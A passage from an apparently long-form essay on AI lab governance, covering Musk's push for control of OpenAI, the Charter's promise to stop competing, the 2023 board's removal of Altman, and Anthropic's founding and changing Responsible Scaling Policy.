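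Brockman and Sutskever were open to Musk having a majority. Local News Matters reports that they proposed a bare majority for him and 11% for each of themselves. They cared more about how long his control would last. In late August they told Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's who advised OpenAI, that they needed an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. They could accept Musk's control for two or three years. When Zilis passed this on, Musk replied seven minutes later that it was "very annoying" and that they should go and start a company.

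He sent Sutskever his own plan at 12:40 a.m. on 13 September, saying he was very tired. He would appoint four directors and the other founders would have three seats. This meant he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that would "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 members, or probably 16 "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". He would then have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that if everyone else they had asked to join the board was truly against them, "we should probably lose".

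Someone determined to keep control forever would probably not have volunteered that last remark. But under the same plan, new directors could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Musk would appoint four of the first seven directors, and any two could block a new one, so he would lose control only if he still wanted to give it up.

Musk told the jury that his control was reasonable at first because he was "providing almost all the money", as Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* reports, and that new investors would then dilute his control. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he compared this to Tesla, where his majority had shrunk to around 15%. Investors do normally get power in return for money, but the Tesla comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because he still runs Tesla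 with that smaller stake.

According to Altman, Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect. When the co-founders asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said that maybe it should pass to his children. Altman called this a "particularly hair-raising moment" in testimony reported in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). If Altman is right about the contract, Musk's refusal to sign is the strongest evidence that he wanted the role for its own sake, because he would have given up only the control he said he didn't want to keep. But Altman was the defendant, and he was recalling a conversation from nine years earlier.

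### The letter of 20 September

A week after Musk's email, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman. They said they had kept quiet about several concerns because they feared losing both men as partners. They were willing to give up equity and personal control, and to make themselves easy to fire, if that let them work with Musk. But they had not thought seriously about what would happen if they succeeded, because doing so "seemed so hubristic".

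They told Musk that he had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but had shown during the negotiation that absolute control was "extremely important" to him. For instance, he had said he hated being a chief executive, yet insisted on the job so that everyone would know he was in charge. They feared that as the company got closer to AGI he would decide to keep his control, whatever he intended at the time. They argued that since OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship, it should not adopt a structure that would let him become a dictator.

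That last argument works even if Musk's intentions were good. He was asking his partners to rely on how he would act in the future, and they could avoid that risk by choosing another structure.

They were almost as suspicious of Altman. "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you," they wrote, adding that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. OpenAI's 2024 post quotes the criticism of Musk in its main text, but the criticism of Altman appears only in the attached letter.

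The letter does praise Altman for having "stood his ground" on long-term control of AGI when Brockman and Sutskever were ready to ignore the question. This is evidence that he cared about the issue, but he would also have resisted Musk if he had wanted the top job himself. Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of money within two or three years had kept them from pressing the point. Because they wrote this at the time and against their own interest, it deserves more weight than most of what the founders said in court.

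Musk answered nine minutes later, according to the timestamps in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw," he wrote. He said they could do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would not fund it until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was a fool paying for their startup. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. He also told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, had found their messages childish at times, and needed ten days away to think.

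### Tesla, and two accounts of the break

Musk returned to the problem on 31 January 2018. He wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that he could think of only two remedies, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, or perhaps both. Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve "as its cash cow". A finished self-driving system would sell cars, and the revenue would pay for AGI. Musk forwarded the suggestion to Brockman and Sutskever, calling it "exactly right", although he thought even Tesla had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google.

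The team did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk left OpenAI's board in February. He told the staff to pursue whatever path they saw to raising billions a year, and said he would develop advanced AI at Tesla. In December he said that without a dramatic change, the chance that OpenAI would matter next to Google was "0%. Not 1%."

OpenAI says Musk would accept nothing less than control of the company. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) adds that he withheld funding midway through the 2017 talks and that Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations. Musk says his partners went back on an agreement, and he told the jury that they wanted to own as much of a for-profit as they could. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he gave about $38 million in all, although in 2015 he had offered to cover any part of a $1 billion commitment that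 others did not provide.

Later events partly support each side. In March 2019, eighteen months after agreeing to stay a nonprofit, OpenAI created a for-profit arm, much as Musk had feared. The nonprofit's board controlled it and capped investors' returns, unlike what he accused his partners of wanting. Musk had told them they needed billions a year "immediately or forget it". He turned down the shares they offered him, which counts against greed as his motive for joining or leaving.

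It is harder to clear him of wanting a decisive role. He gave the project much less money once he could not control it, and from 2017 on, each solution he preferred put the work in a company he would run. But he was willing to let OpenAI continue as a nonprofit without him in charge, and he may have sincerely believed that only Tesla could pay for AGI. He was wrong, since OpenAI raised the money elsewhere.

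Altman became chief executive of the new company and also sat on the nonprofit's board, the combination he had advised against in 2015. Five of the eight directors were not employees, so he lacked the kind of control Musk had asked for. He has repeatedly said he has no direct stake in OpenAI, though he told the court he has an indirect one through Y Combinator. If so, money explains little about why he wanted the job, and that question, which Brockman and Sutskever had asked him, remains unanswered.

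### What the trial added

Musk's suit accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. He asked the court to remove both from their posts and to direct any damages to OpenAI's charitable arm rather than to him. The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought no single person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that he also explained why he had doubted that Musk would step back. He had worked with many startups, and he made the sensible observation, which applies equally to Altman himself, that leaders rarely give up power over a successful one.

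Musk's lawyer showed the jury private notes in which Brockman had weighed a for-profit against a nonprofit in August 2017. Fortune (2026) called the notes the most damaging evidence for the claim that Musk's partners had deceived him. Brockman said his stake was now worth about $30 billion. Nobody could have foreseen that figure in 2017, but the notes support his and Sutskever's earlier admission, in their letter, that they had let money affect their judgment.

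The most awkward testimony for Musk came from Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair. Taylor said that in February 2025, while Musk was suing to defend the nonprofit, a group led by Musk's AI company, xAI, formally offered to buy it for $97 billion. Taylor found that "contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit", because the buyers were for-profit investors. Musk could reply that he was trying to buy back a charity he believed had been stolen. Altman thought Musk was jealous and wanted to hold back a competitor. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty, citing the board's brief dismissal of him in 2023 and former colleagues who had called him untrustworthy.

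On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Fortune (2026) noted that the jury had not ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jury also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted wrongly by hiring away its staff for a rival business. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW.

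### The promise to stop competing

Six weeks after Musk left the board, Altman sent him a draft charter, and Musk replied within the hour that it "sounds fine". The OpenAI Charter, published that month, April 2018, expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve it.

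OpenAI's founders promised more plainly than any others in the field to accept advanced AI built by someone else, and they stated in advance the condition for doing so. They repeated the promise in 2019 when they announced the for-profit arm, saying they were willing to merge with another organisation that shared their values, even if investors received nothing. The promise does not look like mere publicity, since Brockman had written privately the year before that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

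OpenAI could easily avoid keeping this promise, though, because it would judge for itself whether a rival was careful, shared its values and was close enough to success. In 2018 the rival most likely to succeed first was DeepMind. OpenAI's founders had called DeepMind's leader a possible dictator, so they were unlikely to think it qualified. The promise is also weakest in a close race. If OpenAI gave a rival a 60% chance of success within two years and itself 55%, it could say that nobody was clearly ahead and keep going. The rival could reason the same way, and the two would end up in the race that the Charter was meant to prevent.

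OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise, but it has stopped emphasising it. The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, set out five principles for OpenAI's work, and the promise was not among them. Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside. Altman did not go that far, but he did not reaffirm the promise either. He did say that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said that the five principles guided its work.

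In the new text, OpenAI does expect periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. It could do that and still compete, whereas its promise in the Charter was to give up its own attempt. OpenAI does not appear to have explained publicly when that promise would apply, beyond the Charter's example.

One legal change could make the promise easier to keep. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware got it to commit that its directors would consider only the mission when making decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring, considers this the most important of the 20 concessions they secured. Directors who wanted to help a safer rival could argue that the mission allowed it, even if shareholders lost money,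 but the commitment doesn't require them to help.

### "For no one to have the ring"

About two weeks before the new principles appeared, Altman published a blog post comparing the desire to control AGI to Tolkien's ring. He used the comparison to explain the "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies, writing that "Once you see AGI you can't unsee it." As a remedy, he wanted the technology to be shared widely and "no one to have the ring". According to PC Gamer, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder, but not to have all the power".

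The ring in his comparison stands for the ambition, not the technology, so he could ask everyone to give it up while his own company kept building AGI. Sharing the technology would help in some ways, because if many people and firms have powerful AI, no single owner can use it to dominate the rest. He had put this idea to Musk in 2015.

But using a technology doesn't give people control over it. Someone who pays for ChatGPT can ask it for almost anything, yet has no say in how OpenAI trains the next model, when it releases one, or whether it stops. Altman partly acknowledges this in the principles, writing that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not only from the labs. He does not say which decisions OpenAI would hand over, or to whom. The Charter at least described a situation in which the company would stop trying to be first.

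## The OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Within five days he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had removed him had left the board. OpenAI already had the kind of board that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking for, one that could overrule the people in charge. This was the first time its directors had used that power against the chief executive.

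The nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's for-profit arm. Its duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, rather than to investors. When OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal, it pointed out that most directors were independent and that those directors held no equity. Microsoft owned 49% of the for-profit arm but had no insight into the board's work, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's billions can't buy a voting seat on new OpenAI board*.

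Altman and Brockman held two of the six seats. The other four directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They could form a majority without Altman and Brockman only if all four agreed. Sutskever later said under oath that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That happened only because several directors left in quick succession, so the board became able to check Altman partly by accident.

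### Five days in November

On Friday the 17th the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered its work. It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman, though it expected him to stay at the company. He quit that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three colleagues had left too.

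By Saturday Altman was negotiating to return, and much of the pressure on the board came from Microsoft, according to Fortune's *In the battle to bring Altman back to OpenAI* (2023). California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI* reports that Microsoft's lawyers had meanwhile drawn up papers for a new company for his team. That weekend the directors also held a call with Anthropic, a rival lab, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership.

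The talks with Altman failed on Sunday. The board replaced Murati, who had been pressing for his return, with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would run an AI research group at Microsoft. Shear soon threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

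On Monday employees circulated a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Roughly 745 of about 770 employees signed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's drama has two likely endings. Microsoft will like either one* (2023). The signers included Sutskever.

The board gave in on Tuesday and agreed to reinstate Altman as chief executive. He did not regain his board seat, and he faced an internal investigation, Fortune (2023) noted. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. By the end of the month Microsoft had a non-voting observer on the board.

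### What has come out since

The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had accurately described its decision and reasons, and had acted within its broad discretion. But it also found that the board had rushed, without telling important people in advance, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board then declared full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

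Toner and McCauley were less satisfied. In a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

Much of the directors' evidence became public through Musk's lawsuit. In October 2025, Musk's lawyer questioned Sutskever under oath. The partial record, posted on LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, describes a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the independent directors. In it, he accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear".

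At the trial in May 2026, Toner described a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's "honesty and candor" and "his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). She also testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Yet Murati had worked to bring Altman back, so people could share the directors' complaint without wanting him removed.

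WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause the dismissal. But Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Both accounts can be true if the directors thought no particular product was dangerous but doubted that they could oversee safety through a chief executive whose word they did not trust.

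In April 2026, a few weeks before the trial, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*. They drew on Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who had led safety work at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), some directors had concluded from such documents that Altman's job "entrusted him with the future of humanity, but he could not be trusted". Tech Brew relates that the reporters also found that WilmerHale had produced no written report. If so, outsiders have only the summary from OpenAI, which had already rehired Altman.

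Mother Jones (2026) reports that most of the more than 100 people the reporters interviewed described Altman as having a relentless drive for power. Sue Yoon, a former board member, described him more mildly, as a man who could convince himself of the changing claims he made in his sales pitches. Her account is closer to self-deception than to deliberate deceit, but it would leave a board no better informed.

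Altman called the article "incendiary" in a blog post. He also wrote there that he was not proud of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board", TheWrap reported. In court he denied trying to deceive the directors and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

Sutskever and Amodei now run competing labs, which is a reason to be cautious about what they say today. But Sutskever wrote his memo while he still worked at OpenAI, and by the time of the trial he held a stake in the company worth about $7 billion, so he had little financial reason to discredit its chief executive.

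### Why legal authority did not hold

The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his successor.

Money was one reason the staff objected. OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares at a valuation above $80 billion, according to SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft swallows OpenAI's core team*, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. An article quoted on Slashdot says some employees feared losing the chance to sell millions of dollars' worth of shares. But once most colleagues had signed the letter, anyone who held out risked being left in an empty company, whatever they thought of Altman or the money, so the 745 signatures can't be read as separate judgments of Altman.

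Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to leave believable. SemiAnalysis thought that starting a new company would have set Altman's team back by more than a year. At Microsoft, they could continue their work almost at once. Nadella denied in court that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement, but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026). Inshorts' *Microsoft spurred $25-bn plan in 24 hrs to absorb OpenAI* puts the estimate at $25 billion.

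OpenAI had already depended on Microsoft in less visible ways. According to Tech Brew's account of the investigation, Amodei had made the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival his main safety demand during Microsoft's 2019 investment. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger made under that promise. The nonprofit still legally controlled the company, but it now needed an investor's consent to keep that promise.

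The offer also undermined the directors' best argument for standing firm. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would betray the mission. He remembered Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Her reply makes sense in principle, because OpenAI was only a means to the mission. But destroying the company would not have stopped its work if the staff had moved to Microsoft, where the same people would have built much the same systems with no nonprofit above them.

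Poor communication made this worse. Nadella testified that he had no warning and could not get clear answers from the directors, and he called the affair "amateur city", as Courthouse News reports. The directors mentioned lying and concerns about safety protocols, but he was not convinced and suspected jealousy or a misunderstanding. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The directors may have kept quiet partly to protect Murati, who had supplied most of the screenshots in the memo. Still, they were asking hundreds of people to accept a serious accusation without evidence, while Altman was free to talk to everyone.

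Altman also helped choose the people who would oversee him next. During the crisis, he texted with Microsoft executives about candidates for the new board. One of the executives, Kevin Scott, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google Cloud, according to GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’*. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which included removing the old directors. Altman said he had gone back because he "cared about the mission and the people". Although he accepted an investigation and almost four months without a board seat, which someone set on complete control would have resisted, he did not leave the mission to Murati or Shear.

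Sutskever said in his deposition that he now expected whoever ends up in charge of AGI to most likely be very good with power, and that picking that person would be like "choosing between different politicians". If he is right, a board that needs to remove the head of a leading lab will usually face someone skilled at keeping the job.

### The directors as a small group acting alone

The same events can make the directors look like the ones who acted alone. Four people tried to change the leadership of the world's best-known AI company over a weekend without consulting its staff, its largest investor or Altman, whom they were accusing.

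The board's evidence was weaker than the memo's 52 pages suggest. Sutskever had taken much of it from Murati and believed it without checking. The memo said that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator for similar behaviour, a claim Sutskever got from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. Sutskever never asked that executive about it, and Altman maintains that nobody fired him. The memo named people the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever recalled no discussion of speaking to them. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to them, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

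Requiring four people to agree protects against error only if they judge separately. If each would wrongly act 16% of the time alone, as in the earlier example, four independent judges who must all agree would wrongly act about once in 1,600 times, but four who rely on the same mistaken evidence would still do so 16% of the time. OpenAI's directors were between these two cases, since Toner and McCauley had dealt with Altman themselves and knew without a memo how the board had heard about ChatGPT.

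Sutskever's motives were mixed. The memo complained that Altman had undermined him personally, and he testified to feeling "a great deal of ownership" over the company, as quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. He was "very unhappy" about the proposed merger with Anthropic, and when asked why, said, "I just didn't want to." He recalled the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner has publicly denied this, according to Marketing AI Institute, and also denies having arranged the call. If his memory is accurate, the other directors were willing to let another lab take over the work, but he could not accept that. He might have had good reasons for opposing the merger that he did not give.

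There are two objections to this reading. First, the directors had a legal right to decide, which Joliot-Curie and Hall never had, and choosing a chief executive is an ordinary part of a board's job. Second, the unilateralist's curse is worst when nobody can reverse the step, and employees and Microsoft reversed this one in less than a week.

The directors' secrecy is harder to defend, although they had some grounds for it. After Toner published an article in October 2023 that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported it. If a director had given Altman weeks of warning, the board might have lost the votes it needed to act. But the directors could have kept the surprise and still given others something to check, by suspending Altman during an investigation and preparing an account of their reasons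 to show Nadella and the staff on the first day.

### Who can dismiss the chief executive now

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, according to Bloomberg. Before that, the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive directly. He now answers to the board of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can replace that company's directors. If they refused to dismiss the chief executive, the Foundation would have to replace them with people who would. This extra step may matter little while the two boards have much the same leadership. Taylor chairs both, ABC7 News reported.

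The directors' duties have changed more. The old board owed investors nothing. Under OpenAI's commitment to the attorneys general, the company's directors must now weigh shareholders' interests too, except in decisions about safety and security. If the board lost trust in a chief executive's honesty today, it would therefore have to show that his honesty was a safety matter or take investors' losses into account.

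The Foundation also has a great deal to lose. It holds 26% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM*. That stake was worth about $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation that Ortutay and O'Brien reported in May 2026, so a dismissal that reduced the company's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation about $22 billion. The valuation was about ten times what it had been when the staff revolted. Olson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that the new directors were pressing the company harder to deliver returns and that there was "little chance of another dramatic termination".

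## Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence: new labs founded because others were not trusted

OpenAI's directors tried to remove a leader they did not trust. Others who no longer trusted OpenAI left and started their own labs. Dario Amodei and six colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021, Elon Musk started xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. All three men had helped build OpenAI, and each had warned that advanced AI could be disastrous.

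### Seven people leave OpenAI

Anthropic's published reason for its founding was the need for safety research. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, "but we aren't confident it will go well". Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) reports a blunter reason from several former employees, who said the founders thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Some added that Amodei and Sam Altman had clashed personally.

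In 2019 Amodei found that Microsoft could veto any merger OpenAI made under its promise to stop competing with a safer rival, which gave him a concrete reason for distrust.

The group could have stayed and bargained. Its members had led the work on GPT-3, then the best-known large language model, so a threat to resign would have given them leverage. But they would still have depended on Altman to keep his promises, and in 2023 even a majority of OpenAI's board could not remove him for long. They could also have joined DeepMind, or set up an institute to study models that other companies built. Such an institute would have needed a lab to give it access, which was unlikely in 2021. The idea was not absurd, though, since by late 2026 Anthropic itself was giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.

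Money is a poor explanation for Anthropic's founding, though it may explain more of what came later. Nobody could have counted on getting rich from a new safety-minded lab, and Amodei has written that all the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He also has personal reasons to want powerful AI. He trained as a biologist, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, as Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. But a person who wants cures could accept them from any lab, so this better explains why he works on AI than why he runs a company.

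### The argument for a careful lab at the frontier

People in the field call the most capable current models "the frontier". Anthropic's case for working there has six steps and draws on *Core views* and a later essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

1. Powerful AI is probably coming soon, whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. Nobody yet knows how to train very powerful AI to behave reliably well.
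3. The size of the danger is not fixed. It depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.
4. Researchers can learn to make AI safe only by working on the most capable models.
5. A company that has such models can also influence how its rivals behave.
6. The world is therefore safer with a safety-focused company at the frontier than without one.

The fourth step most distinguishes Anthropic from a university department, and Anthropic gave several reasons for it. Some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how well these methods work as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from studying them.

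Amodei calls the fifth step a "Race to the Top". When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. Amodei also insists that the strategy is not a race to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes a dangerous one. If so, Anthropic can do good without winning, whereas Altman argued in 2015 that someone other than Google should be first.

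The inequality for OpenAI's founding needs one more term to cover this. As before, g and n are the risks of catastrophe if a rival or the new lab builds AGI first, s is the new lab's chance of being first, and h is the risk added by competition. Let r be the amount by which the new lab's example and research lower the risk from a rival. Founding the lab makes the world safer only if

s(g − n) + (1 − s)r > h

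With the earlier figures, including a 20% chance that the new lab is first, the lab's own caution cuts the overall risk by 4 percentage points, while the race adds 5. If rivals learn enough from the lab to cut their own risk by 3 points, the total reduction rises to 6.4 points and the lab is worth founding. If they cut it by only 1 point, the total reduction is 4.8 points and the lab does slightly more harm than good.

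So rivals must copy Anthropic's caution more than they respond to its speed. Anthropic must also stay more careful than its rivals, even as customers and investors press it to be less careful, or the difference between g and n will disappear. And work at the frontier has to teach people how to make AI safe faster than it teaches them how to make AI powerful.

Another condition is that the company would notice if the whole project were a mistake. *Core views* allows for a "pessimistic" scenario in which nobody can make advanced AI safe, and says Anthropic's job would then be to prove this and raise the alarm. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But people who already believed this would mostly not have joined, and those who come to believe it tend to leave, so the remaining staff are likely to be more optimistic than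 the people who once considered working there.

### How far the company meant to push

In 2023 Anthropic said it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It trained the first version of its AI model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic released Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

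*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes one critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Many employees have denied that the company broke any such promise, and without a written commitment outsiders cannot settle the matter.

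By September 2026 Anthropic was in the lead, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), which described it as "currently winning that AI race". Amodei admits there is a "real tension" in this position. A leading company can do more to pull its rivals towards better practices, but its lead also speeds up the field.

### The promise to pause

When critics complained about Anthropic's speed, employees pointed to a different promise, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls hearing from Anthropic staff more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

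Anthropic first issued the policy in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required. If the models reached a level before its safeguards were ready, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

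The third version, in February 2026, dropped this commitment. It lists the measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever others do and, separately, more demanding ones that it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that the company did not lower any protection it already had.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the levels had proved hard to measure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that newer models were out before the results came in. Second, governments had done less than it had hoped. Third, no single company could put some of the later safeguards in place by itself. The research organisation RAND had described the security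 needed to keep the most capable states from stealing a model as "currently not possible".

An argument about rivals was behind all three labs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that if a careful developer stops and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. An executive similarly told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark reprinted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

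This is the "better me than them" argument again, now as a reason for an existing lab to keep going. It may be right, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it made the promise. A promise to pause matters only when pausing has a downside, and the most predictable downside is that a rival catches up. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". In its favour, it changed the policy openly, before reaching the levels where it would have had to either stop or break its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely still regard this as a broken commitment, and that some no longer put any value on labs' safety promises.

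Anthropic replaced the promise with a conditional one. It will keep to the stricter, industry-wide list when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too. Like OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival, this leaves the company to judge whether its condition is met. If every lab waits until it is confident, none will be the first to follow the list.

Anthropic went first on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and might extend the delay in January if its safety and security work was not far enough along. Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that the company was also moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work, after dozens had already moved. According to a passage of the essay quoted by Johnson in *Anthropic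 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic had also recently held back some finished models because its systems for catching misuse were not good enough.

The delay is some evidence against the company's reasoning in February, since a leading lab was able to hold back for a while without waiting for anyone else. But six weeks is short, and investors do not seem to have expected it to cost much, since the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try this itself for 14 days.

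A decision to wait also differs from a promise to wait, because the company can reverse the decision as freely as it made it. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December.

### Amodei on prophets and companies

Amodei has criticised the wish for a decisive role more directly than any other head of a lab. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on the good that AI could do, he wrote that he was often put off by people, including leaders of AI companies, who talk as if their mission were to bring about the new world single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world unilaterally, or to think of technical goals in religious terms.

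Amodei (2026) returned to this in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he complains about people who think about the risks of AI "in a quasi-religious way". He lists governments and then AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power, and acknowledges that this is awkward for the head of an AI company to write. The companies own the data centres, train the models, know best how to use them, and could in some cases influence millions of users. He concludes that the companies' governance deserves a lot of scrutiny.

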